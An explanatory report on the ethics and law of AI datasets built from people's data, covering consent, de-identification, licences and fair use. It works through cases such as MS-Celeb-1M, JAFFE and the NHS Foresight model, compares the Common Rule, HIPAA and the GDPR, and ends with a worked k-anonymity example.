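# Consent, de-identification and licensing of AI datasets made from people

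## What these datasets contain and whose permission is at stake

A human-derived dataset is a collection of records, texts or images that come from or depict people, which developers use to train or test an AI system. Most such datasets contain medical records, social data (posts, chats and interviews) or face images. Arguments over them are usually about consent, de-identification, licences and fair use. These protect different people, and much confusion comes from answering an objection about one by pointing to another. For example, a woman may complain that nobody asked before using her face, and the curator (the person or organisation that assembled the dataset) may reply that the photograph had an open licence, which does not answer her objection about consent.

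MIMIC-III, a set of intensive care records, is a typical medical example. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 200 datasets and places MIMIC-III among those with strong guarantees against re-identification (linking a record back to a particular person).

People often put social data online themselves, which can make it look less private, but they may not have chosen to make it public. Pokec, a social network popular in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, made profiles public by default. This allowed the curators of a dataset to collect users' profiles, including details of their politics, education, marital status and children. Fabris and colleagues call such defaults arguably misleading and do not count them as freely given consent.

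The best-known case involving face images is MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that the researchers began with a list of a million supposed celebrities, chose 100,000 of them and downloaded their pictures from search engines. They interpreted "celebrity" broadly, so the dataset included private persons, journalists and outspoken privacy advocates, none of whom had agreed to be included.

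### Training and testing

To train an AI system, the developer gives it examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it does well on those examples. To test it, the developer keeps the parameters fixed and counts how often the system is right on new examples. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the definitions in the EU's AI Act, describes training data as data for "fitting its learnable parameters" and testing data as data for "an independent evaluation". Developers also set aside validation data to tune the training process.

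Facebook researchers built the face recognition system DeepFace in 2014. They trained it on four million images of more than 4,000 people, taken from Facebook profiles. They then tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of over 13,000 photographs from the web, where it reached 97.35% accuracy. These figures come from *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021), a survey of 133 face datasets that together hold some 145 million images of 17.7 million people.

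Whether pictures are used for training or testing matters to the people in them, because training can leave a trace of them in the model. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have got image generators such as Stable Diffusion to produce near-copies of training pictures by typing in captions from the training data. Testing leaves no such trace, and the tester can keep the pictures on its own systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, has kept some test images closed to the public and let developers access them only through its own test environment.

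Testing a face recognition system can also harm the people in the test set, because the system computes a face template for them, a list of numbers it uses to compare faces. NIST's tests of commercial systems have used photographs from an archive of Mexican visa applications. People submit visa photographs in order to travel, so using them for testing is secondary use, meaning use of data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for.

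Researchers can also use a dataset for purposes it wasn't designed for. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) gives the history of JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women posing facial expressions. Lyons and two colleagues designed it in 1996 to test a model of how humans perceive expressions, and trained no learning algorithm on it. Other researchers later used the photographs to train, validate and test expression classifiers. The term "training set" therefore describes how someone used a dataset, and gives little information about what the people in it agreed to.

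### The parties and the four instruments

The data subject is the person whom a record, text or image is about. The rights holder owns the copyright in a text or photograph. For a photograph, the rights holder is usually the photographer or their employer. The host is the website or hospital that keeps the material and controls access to it. The curator assembles and releases the dataset, and the later user downloads it to train a model, test one or make another dataset.

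Hong and colleagues give a longer list of parties, which extends the framework in Khan and Hanna's *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* (2022). One party in that framework is the model subject, the person about whom the finished system makes decisions. Such a system may screen a job applicant who appears nowhere in its training data.

**Informed consent** is a data subject's free agreement to a described use of their data, given in advance and with knowledge of the relevant facts. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) divide it into information, comprehension and voluntariness in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*. The person must be told enough about the study, understand what they are told, and be free to refuse. Consent protects data subjects' say over how their data is used, although research rules sometimes allow a study to proceed without it.

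**De-identification** means removing or altering details so that a record no longer readily identifies a person. It protects the data subject against the risk that an employer or a stranger could find out whose record it is. A patient who objects to the research itself has just as much reason to object after their name is removed.

**A licence** is a rights holder's permission to copy or reuse a work on stated terms. It protects the rights holder's control over the work and addresses complaints about unauthorised copying. A data use agreement, common with medical data, similarly sets out by contract what an approved recipient may do with a dataset.

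**Fair use** is a doctrine of US copyright law that protects people who make new uses of existing works by allowing some copying without the rights holder's permission. Courts judge it on four factors. It is a defense against claims of copyright infringement, and Lyons points out that it does not change the need for informed consent to use photographs of private individuals.

A dataset's licence can be separate from the licences of the works in it. DataComp CommonPool is a table of 12.8 billion image links and their captions. Its licence permits commercial use, but Hong and colleagues note that it covers only the table, not the linked images. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) makes the general point that a curator's choice of licence does not guarantee that the works inside the dataset are properly licensed. A company that relies only on the dataset's licence may still face a claim from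 a photographer.

### One photograph, several objections

Suppose a regional newspaper's staff photographer takes a picture of a nurse speaking about conditions at her hospital during a public meeting. The paper posts the picture on its website with her name in the caption. Some years later, a university team building a face dataset finds the picture by typing names into an image search engine. The team crops it to the nurse's face, files it under her name and releases the dataset for non-commercial research. A company downloads the dataset and trains a commercial recognition system on it. The nurse first learns of this when a reporter calls her.

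The table lists who could object and whether each instrument would answer the objection.

| Who objects, and on what ground | Consent | De-identification | Licence | Fair use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse (data subject): nobody asked her before using her face | Yes, if she agreed to this use beforehand | No | No | No |
| The nurse: strangers can recognise or trace her through the dataset | Only if she knew of the risk and accepted it | Yes, as far as it works; deleting her name leaves her face | No | No |
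| The newspaper (rights holder): the team copied its photograph | No | No; a blurred copy is still a copy | Yes, if its terms cover the use | Possibly, in the United States |
| The newspaper's website (host): automated downloading broke its terms of service | No | No | Only if it also permits the downloading | No; the complaint is about contract, not copyright |
| The university team (curator): the company ignored the research-only condition | No | No | Yes, if the team grants commercial rights | No, where the condition is part of a contract |
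| A passer-by whom the finished system mistakes for the nurse (model subject) | No | No | No | No |

The most common mistake is to treat the newspaper's permission as if it were the nurse's. Fabris and colleagues observe that people in computer vision often confuse copyright with consent. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known open licences, warned in its March 2019 statement *Use and Fair Use* that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy".

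The mistake is easier to make with selfies. If the nurse had taken the picture herself and posted it under an open licence, she would have been both data subject and rights holder. The licence would have allowed others to copy the photograph, but it could not settle whether she had also agreed to let a company measure her face.

Face recognition datasets are especially hard to de-identify because they are useful only if the faces are recognisable. The team could replace the nurse's name with a number, but anyone could still run her photo through a reverse image search. Researchers who audited ImageNet, a large general-purpose image collection, identified people in it that way.

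Some privacy statutes, including Oregon's, do not apply to de-identified data, so a curator who de-identifies data well may no longer need consent that the law would otherwise require. This changes the curator's obligations, but it does not mean that the data subject agreed.

### Why the habits differ

Before AI, hospitals already had a culture of patient confidentiality, and biomedical research had developed the first protocols for protecting human subjects. According to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), people usually consent when a clinic or research team collects their data, and data use agreements bind those who receive it later. The paper warns that large models strain this arrangement because developers pool decades of datasets from studies with different purposes and protocols.

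People asked for consent under this system sometimes refuse. In a US trial of early help for premature infants with low birth weight, 1,302 infants met the criteria and the parents of 274 refused. The trial's data later became a dataset for research on fair risk assessment. Newer projects also ask for consent. *OpenMHC* (2026) uses phone sensor readings and questionnaires from volunteers in a heart study, and includes screenshots of the screens on which they gave consent.

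Face research began in much the same way. Raji and Fried describe a first era of photo shoots, in which researchers recruited models, controlled the lighting and often recorded the subjects' consent. This was slow and expensive. In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild showed that the web could supply faces in ordinary poses and lighting at far lower cost. Demand for data surged after DeepFace, and the average face dataset grew from about 2,000 images before 1996 to about 2.6 million after 2014.

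Raji and Fried write that obtaining subjects' consent became unmanageable at that scale. This is true, but the choice of source contributed as much as the size, because search engines return pictures of faces, usually with no way to contact the people in them.

Andrews and colleagues explain that many web-scraped face datasets never came before an ethics board because research regulations define human-subjects research narrowly and class existing, publicly available data as minimal risk.

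Research on social data has relied on the same exemption. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 727 studies that used Reddit posts. Only 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record that the study was exempt, and 6.1% mentioned consent, while 28.5% quoted users word for word. Some studies may have had a review that they did not report, but brevity is unlikely to explain why so many more studies quoted users than mentioned consent.

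There is a reasonable case for using public posts without consent. People who post in public expect strangers to read them, asking millions of users one by one is not feasible, and surveyed staff of research ethics boards tend to think consent is unnecessary for public data.

In a survey of Twitter users that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, 61.2% did not know that researchers used tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not do so without permission. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to agree with the majority. It holds that people share information with expectations that depend on the setting, and that moving the information elsewhere can breach those expectations even if it was never secret. Hong and colleagues add that scattered facts are protected by being hard to find, and that a scraper removes this protection by gathering them in one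 place.

The argument that a picture can be used because it is public is even weaker for the nurse, because the newspaper, not she, put hers online. Laws differ on how much publicity should count. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data even when they are public, while California's privacy statute exempts much of what a person has made public or the media have spread widely.

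Medical data lose much of their practical protection once they reach the open web. One person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-and-text pairs released as links, and wanted them taken down. One of the curators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the curators hosted none of them.

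## What consent requires and when rules allow data use without it

Informed consent entered modern research ethics through medicine. The first requirement of the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, is the subject's voluntary consent. Later codes and laws extended the idea from experiments on people's bodies to studies of their records and photographs. They also added exceptions, which many of the medical and social datasets used to build AI systems depend on.

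### What valid consent involves

Consent to a dataset requires that people be informed, understand what they are told and be free to refuse. It also requires a description of the data's purpose and the chance to change their minds later, because the data may circulate for decades.

Any of these conditions can fail even when the paperwork is in order. Andrews and colleagues discuss an ethnicity recognition study in which researchers obtained consent, then trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. Such a model could help the Chinese state watch Uyghurs, and it is unclear whether the participants knew enough to consider this risk. In another case, people trying to reduce racial bias in a dataset approached homeless people of colour, who may find an offer of payment hard to refuse.

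Children and some ill or disabled people cannot consent alone. Andrews and colleagues recommend that curators get a guardian's consent and the person's own agreement, known as assent. If the person refuses, the curator should leave them out even if the guardian consents.

They also recommend that curators write down a dataset's purpose, including who may use it and for what, before collecting any data. A curator who writes the purpose afterwards can fit it to whatever they gathered.

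The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent and request erasure of their data. These rights are of little use to people who don't know their data was collected. People can ask to be removed from FFHQ, a scraped face dataset, but Andrews and colleagues call this option hollow because people may not know they are in the dataset. Withdrawal also affects only the copies that the curator still controls.

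### The JAFFE photographs

The women who posed for JAFFE, a Japanese dataset of facial expressions, knew their images were being collected. According to Lyons, an ethics committee oversaw the project, and the women's consent depended on the dataset's terms of use. These allowed non-commercial scientific research and limited reproduction in scholarly articles but prohibited redistribution.

The artist Trevor Paglen and the media scholar Kate Crawford showed the photographs twice without getting the women's consent. They showed them from September 2019 to February 2020 in "Training Humans", an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan about how AI datasets represent and label people, and in January 2020 at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant.

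The foundation said in a letter that the exhibitions were non-commercial scientific research. Lyons replies that visitors to the Milan show bought tickets and that the museum shop sold a catalogue containing JAFFE images. Crawford told an interviewer that people who recognised themselves in the exhibition could have their picture removed. Lyons answers that consent must come first. In practice, a woman who posed in Japan in 1996 was also unlikely to visit a gallery in Milan and see her picture there.

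Visitors and professional photographers took pictures of the display, and these spread through social media and news sites. One picture, which went on sale at Getty Images, showed the face of a JAFFE volunteer who by then had a public career. She was shocked when Lyons told her. After several days of emails and calls, he persuaded Getty to take the picture down, but he could not undo the spread of pictures elsewhere.

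Lyons co-created JAFFE and writes as an angry party to the dispute. The artists had a serious purpose, since the public can hardly debate face datasets it has never seen. But JAFFE's curators, unlike those of a scraped dataset, knew who was in the photographs, so the artists could have asked permission. They could also have masked the faces, as Lyons did when he reproduced a screenshot in his essay. Lyons has much the stronger case on whether the exhibitions kept to the terms.

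### Specific, broad and dynamic consent, and opt-outs

"Non-commercial scientific research" is a broad enough description that it covered training expression classifiers on JAFFE, even though that use was unplanned. Forms of consent differ in how much future use they cover and in who decides about a new use.

With specific consent, a person agrees to one study, and researchers who want to use the data for another must ask again. This gives participants the most control. It is hard to use for a general-purpose training set, because the curator cannot list all later uses in advance and may not be able to find the participants years later.

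Broad consent covers a field of future research, and an institution decides which projects fall within it. UK Biobank, a health study of half a million British volunteers, uses broad consent. The volunteers do not approve individual projects, so they have to trust the institution. At the end of April 2026, UK Biobank discovered that someone was offering participants' data for sale on a consumer website. Specific consent usually means that fewer people receive the data, though it would not have stopped a thief or a careless recipient either.

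With dynamic consent, researchers stay in contact with participants through a website or app, where participants can approve all uses, choose case by case or opt in to particular kinds of research. Andrews and colleagues report successful examples and suggest, as an alternative, a board of participants that decides for everyone. Dynamic consent suits a cohort that a research team already knows, but it requires a good deal of effort from participants, and people without reliable internet access need another way to respond.

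Under an opt-out, records are included unless the person objects. Silence is not consent under the GDPR, so an opt-out is better understood as a safeguard for data use that has another legal basis. It protects only people who have heard of it, so publicity matters. In September 2026 the British health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs that mistrust of Palantir, an American data company that works for the National Health Service (NHS), was leading patients to opt out of data sharing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, put the increase in opt-outs at roughly 60,000 in four months.

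### Rules that allow use without consent

Three sets of rules govern much of the research use of personal data in the United States and Europe. The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, applies mainly to research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that scrapes photographs at its own expense usually falls outside it. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors, but not most fitness apps or social networks. The GDPR applies to nearly all organisations that handle personal data in the EU, and the UK has kept its own version.

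| Route around consent | What data go in | Who decides | What the data subject hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule, public information | Existing information that is open to the public, even with names | Usually the university's ethics office | Nothing |
| Common Rule, records without identities | Existing private records, if the researcher notes nothing that readily identifies anyone | Usually the university's ethics office | Nothing |
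| Common Rule, waiver | Identifiable private records | An ethics board | Nothing beforehand; sometimes an explanation later |
| HIPAA, waiver | Identifiable health records | An ethics board or privacy board | A general privacy notice, and a record of disclosures on request |
| HIPAA, limited data set | Health records without names and most other direct identifiers, but with dates and towns | The hospital or insurer, which signs a data use agreement with the recipient | A general privacy notice |
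| GDPR, a legal basis other than consent | Any personal data; health data need a further condition | The organisation that controls the data | A notice, or a public statement if telling everyone would take disproportionate effort |

#### The Common Rule

Much AI research falls outside the Common Rule's consent requirements because it does not involve human subjects as the rule defines them. A study involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people or obtains "identifiable private information" about them. Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record, or if it concerns behaviour in a setting where they can reasonably expect not to be observed. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is. A researcher who downloads public posts, or receives hospital records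 without identities, may therefore have no human subjects under the rule.

A study that involves human subjects may still be exempt as secondary research. The exemption covers identifiable information that is publicly available. It also covers private records if the researcher writes down nothing that readily identifies the subjects and does not contact them or try to re-identify them.

An ethics board can waive consent for the use of identifiable private records only if it finds that the research carries no more than minimal risk, that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or without identifiable data, and that the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Minimal risk means that the likely harm is no greater than what people face in daily life or routine examinations.

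The exemption for public information contains no such test, so it in effect treats the risk as small. A board has to consider the risk before it waives consent for hospital records, but a team that collects a million public photographs may never have to ask anyone whether the risk is small.

#### Whether public data carry minimal risk

There is a good argument for presuming that research on public posts doesn't need consent. Anyone can already read a public post, so a researcher who counts words in a million of them adds almost nothing to each author's exposure. To ask for consent, the researcher would have to identify and contact the authors, which is more intrusive than the study itself. A consent requirement would also let people veto research on their own public conduct. People who harass others online would refuse, which would skew the sample toward people with little to hide.

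Publicly visible data can still put people at risk, because the risk depends on how others use it. Andrews and colleagues point out that researchers can combine harmless-looking data to predict facts that a person never disclosed, and cite systems that claim to infer sexual orientation or criminality from faces. A curator may also release the dataset to unvetted users. Even when ethics boards review a project, they are poorly placed to catch these risks, because under the Common Rule they should disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A curator who never speaks to the data subjects is also unlikely to learn what could hurt them.

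Consent would not protect model subjects from these harms, as a defender of the presumption can point out. A company could use the faces of willing volunteers to train a system that guesses sexual orientation, and the system would be just as dangerous to everyone else. This is a reason to regulate such systems directly. But the argument does not address the risk to people in the dataset, whom a stranger may recognise or trace.

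The presumption is therefore reasonable when researchers study public material and publish only totals. It is much weaker when they release faces or word-for-word posts, which AI developers usually want. A sensible rule would depend on what the researcher releases as well as where the material came from.

#### HIPAA

By default, HIPAA requires the patient's written authorisation. The form must specify what information will be disclosed, by whom, to whom and why, and explain how to revoke permission. One form can cover future research if the description is clear enough for the patient to expect it. A hospital generally cannot refuse ordinary treatment to a patient who will not sign.

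HIPAA's exceptions to patient authorisation matter more for large datasets. A board can waive authorisation if the risk to privacy is minimal and the researchers have a plan to protect identifiers and destroy them when they can. A hospital can also release a limited data set under contract. Once data meet HIPAA's standards for de-identification, HIPAA no longer restricts their use, and the hospital doesn't have to list the release if a patient asks where their records went.

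The ethics boards of a Boston hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology waived the requirement for individual consent for MIMIC-III, an intensive care dataset, because the project did not affect anyone's care and the curators had de-identified the records.

A hospital that wants to improve its own services may not need a waiver either. HIPAA lets it use patient data without authorisation for "health care operations", including quality improvement, as long as the main aim is not to produce generalisable knowledge. This limit is hard to apply to AI, because a hospital may build a model to manage its own beds and later publish or sell it.

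#### The GDPR

Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs a legal basis, and consent is one of six. Universities and public health bodies often rely on a task in the public interest. Companies tend to rely on legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the interests of the data subjects. Health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a research provision in national or EU law.

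The regulation treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, as long as the researchers put safeguards in place. They can keep data for longer, and they can refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the work. People can object to the use of their data, but a study may continue anyway if it is necessary for a public-interest task.

The GDPR's preamble also lets people consent to an area of research when researchers cannot yet describe the exact purpose. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar allowance into the law itself. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has since drafted guidance on the research provisions. Privacy Laws & Business (2026) advises life science organisations to study this draft.

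The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, chooses the legal basis. It does not need approval in advance, but it must be able to defend its choice if the regulator asks. Who the controller is can therefore matter a great deal.

### Foresight

In May 2025, researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training an AI model called Foresight on the de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to autocomplete for medical histories. It predicts the next event in a patient's record, such as a diagnosis or a hospital admission, based on the events so far. The training data contained more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023.

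An earlier model of the same name used records from individual NHS hospital trusts, including mental health records. *Foresight* (2022) explains that a research ethics committee had approved the mental health database for secondary analysis, that patients could opt out, and that service users managed its governance.

The national model used data on a different basis. HDR UK's *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public catalogue run by the charity Health Data Research UK, lists 29 datasets. They include hospital, maternity and mental health records, and data that NHS England gathered from family doctors (GPs) during the pandemic. NHS England collected the GP data under a 2020 government direction that restricted their use to Covid-19 purposes. It did not ask patients for consent, but GPs withheld the records of patients who had registered an objection with their practice.

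#### The case for the project

The researchers wanted data on the whole population because smaller datasets leave people out. A model trained on data from few patients with a rare disease will predict badly for them, and the same applies to small ethnic groups. An opt-in study would have had the same weakness, since volunteers differ from people who never reply.

The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed computing platform, and staff had to check any results before release. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data or the model. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* reports that members of the public helped to approve and shape the research. It also says that the model's scope was "currently restricted to Covid-related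 research" and that the team was exploring how to expand it.

#### The GPs' objection

Each GP practice is a data controller, legally responsible for its patients' records, and its partners decide what to share (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). So it mattered that the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that Covid data were training an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office.

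Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reports that David Wrigley of the BMA said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct processes and wanted its assurances in writing. In an RCGP statement (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data "beyond what they've given permission for".

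Strictly, patients had not given permission for the Covid research either. There was a public limit on the research's purpose, and the GPs complained that someone had stretched it. When nobody asks for consent, patients and their doctors have to rely mainly on limits like this.

NHS England agreed in early June 2025 to pause the project while its data protection officer did a review, but it defended the original process. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) quotes NHS England as saying that the research took place under a data sharing agreement with a consortium, and that a group of GP representatives had reviewed the agreement.

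The campaign group medConfidential went through the minutes and reports in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that the GP group discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021. The minutes do not mention Foresight, which began in December 2023. NHS England and the GPs may therefore both be right, since the representatives reviewed a general agreement for Covid research and never saw the AI project that later relied on it. According to medConfidential, a board at Health Data Research UK approved individual projects under the agreement.

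It is harder to settle whether Foresight counted as Covid research. Its catalogue entry mentions the pandemic in the title and describes a plan to predict who would fall ill or die in a future one. A model needs patients' wider medical histories to do that, so the breadth of the data is little evidence that the project went beyond Covid. But the entry also describes plans for "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", with uses such as simulated drug trials, which go well beyond what most people would understand by Covid research.

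De-identification did not remove the issue. The British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, described the data as anonymous. But medConfidential cites ICO guidance that records remain personal data if a code merely replaces the name. It gives the example of a woman with three children, whose dates of birth are probably enough to single her out, so someone who knows them could find everything else in her record.

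Patients could not rely on the national opt-out either. This separate scheme is for people who do not want their confidential records used for research, but NHS England did not apply it to the pandemic data. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for genuine Covid work, so whether it was legitimate here again depends on what Foresight was for.

#### Where the project stands

NHS England paused Foresight. According to minutes of 5 June 2025 cited by medConfidential, it also ended the arrangement under which Health Data Research UK approved projects, and it sent the pending ones to its own independent advisory group. The group at first declined to support most of them.

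The ICO's conclusions are publicly known mainly through medConfidential, a critic of the project. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* says the ICO identified NHS England, not Health Data Research UK, as the controller and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. The investigation report does not appear to be public. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the ICO withheld part of it, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

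In a preprint published in August 2026, the researchers write that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset, and had begun to test its predictions. They had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. The project was still on hold in late 2026, and according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), nobody had submitted it for approval under the normal process. Patients have not yet benefited from it. Better consultation in 2023 might have avoided the delay.

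The government has opened the pandemic GP data to research on other conditions, this time with consent. Under terms that took effect in February 2026, approved studies can receive the GP records of participants who have explicitly agreed to share them, with a separate legal route for people who lack the capacity to decide (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). UK Biobank, Our Future Health and Genomics England were the first to seek approval, and NHS England audited how each obtains consent.

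According to Digital Health's *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025), doctors' representatives had also objected to this plan, arguing that a new use of the data without asking patients could damage fragile trust. The health department replied that it would share data only with explicit consent. Both statements can be true if a volunteer signed a broad consent form years ago and has heard nothing about the pandemic data since.

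The new service also excludes patients who registered an objection with their GP, even if they later joined a study and explicitly agreed to share their records, because NHS England never collected their data, according to its *GP Data for Consented Research Service*. Foresight could not use this route in its present form, since most of the 57 million people in its training data have not joined any of these studies.

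## De-identifying medical records

The British Heart Foundation described Foresight's training records as anonymous, while medConfidential argued that they were still personal data. Which description is right depends on where the law draws the line between the two, and US and European law draw it in different places. Under both, a curator first has to remove direct identifiers, such as names and health service numbers, and then deal with quasi-identifiers, which are details such as birth year and postcode that identify someone only in combination.

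### HIPAA's two standards

HIPAA gives hospitals and insurers two ways to de-identify records. Under Safe Harbor, they remove 18 types of identifier. Under Expert Determination, a specialist assesses the risk of re-identification and decides what has to change.

Safe Harbor covers 18 types of details about the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The table groups these types, which come from eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*.

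| Group | Identifiers to remove |
|---|---|
| Names and places | Names; places smaller than a state |
| Dates | All parts of dates about the patient except the year; ages over 89 |
| Contact and online details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; web addresses; IP addresses |
| Official and technical numbers | Social Security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers |
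| The body | Biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voice prints; full-face photographs and similar images |
| Everything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

A hospital can still keep the first three digits of a ZIP code, the US postcode, if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. It can also put everyone aged 90 or over in a single category.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify someone. *De-identification*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives the examples of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university and a patient who made the news by giving birth to an unusually large number of babies. But "actual knowledge" is a narrow test. A hospital that has read studies on how to re-identify records does not necessarily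 know that a recipient will use those methods. Safe Harbor is therefore easy to follow and check, but a hospital can often satisfy it without asking how unusual its patients are.

Under Expert Determination, an expert must find that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying a patient is "very small", and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small" and doesn't require the expert to hold a particular degree. It suggests that experts consider whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it also appears in a source that contains names, and how well it distinguishes one patient from others. A birth date scores high on all three, while a blood glucose reading changes and rarely appears next to a name outside a clinic.

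A little more detail can make people in a dataset much easier to identify. According to estimates in the HHS guidance, the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents. With the full date of birth and five-digit ZIP code, the figure rises to more than half. The risk also depends on how easily someone can get a list of names to match against the records. North Carolina's voter register was free when HHS wrote its guidance, while Wisconsin's cost over $15,000, so an expert might judge the same table riskier in North Carolina. Because these conditions change, some experts certify a dataset only for a limited time.

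### The European test

The GDPR defines personal data by a test of identifiability rather than a list of identifiers. Data are personal if they relate to someone whom the organisation or another party could identify by means either is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology required. Other data are anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to them.

Many medical datasets are pseudonymised, meaning the curator replaces names with codes and keeps the key separately. A US hospital may keep the key and still treat the coded records as de-identified, as long as it does not derive the codes from patients' details or disclose how to reverse them. In Europe, the records remain personal data for a hospital that holds the key.

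It was less clear whether coded records are also personal data for a recipient who has no key. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed this in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. It invited their comments and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection at EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court annulled that finding, and the Court of Justice set the lower court's judgment aside.

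Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) reports that the court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. The court also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, who may be unable to identify anyone. But the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data, so the SRB's duty did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

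The GDPR may not apply to coded hospital records held by a company that has no realistic way to link them to patients. The hospital that shares them must still tell patients who will receive their records. It also needs a legal basis for the transfer, according to Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026).

A good argument for a test that depends on the recipient is that organisations would have less reason to build a locked research server if the law treated it like a public download. The test's weakness is that data can pass from one recipient to another. The UK Biobank data that someone offered for sale in 2026 could have reached a buyer with far more means of identifying people than the approved researchers had.

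Lawmakers have not settled whether the GDPR's definition of personal data should depend on who receives the data. The European Commission proposed this change in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU's data protection authorities criticised the new definition, as Kaufmann (2026) reports in *EDPB and EDPS release much-anticipated joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus*. National governments deleted it from a draft dated 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that it was still missing from a draft of 21 May.

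Part of it has since returned in a compromise text of 3 September. The text keeps the general definition unchanged but treats pseudonymised data as not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). It was a negotiating draft among governments, not law, so organisations still have to follow the court's ruling.

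### k-anonymity

Under both legal systems, de-identification depends on how easily someone could link a record to a person. For tables, k-anonymity measures part of that risk. A table is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 other records. Curators usually achieve this by making values coarser (generalisation) or removing them (suppression).

Suppose a clinic wants to release eight records with the names removed. A local employer may know a worker's birth year and postcode, so the clinic replaces each birth year with its decade and drops the last digit of each postcode.

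| Birth year | Postcode | Released birth decade | Released postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 40213 | 1960s | 4021* | Asthma |
| 1964 | 40218 | 1960s | 4021* | Diabetes |
| 1967 | 40211 | 1960s | 4021* | Depression |
| 1969 | 40216 | 1960s | 4021* | Asthma |
| 1982 | 40532 | 1980s | 4053* | HIV |
| 1985 | 40537 | 1980s | 4053* | HIV |
| 1986 | 40531 | 1980s | 4053* | HIV |
| 1988 | 40539 | 1980s | 4053* | HIV |

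In the original table, every combination of birth year and postcode is unique, so k, the size of the smallest group of records that share these values, is 1. The released table has two groups of four, so k is 4. An employer looking for a worker born in 1964 with postcode 40218 finds four matching records. If the employer knows nothing else, the chance of picking the right one is 1/4. In general, this chance is at most 1/k.

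The bound applies only to finding the right record, so a diagnosis can still be exposed. A worker born in 1985 in postcode 40537 belongs to the 1980s group, where everyone has HIV. Her employer cannot tell which record is hers but knows for certain that she has HIV. Even the mixed group reveals that none of its members came in with HIV.

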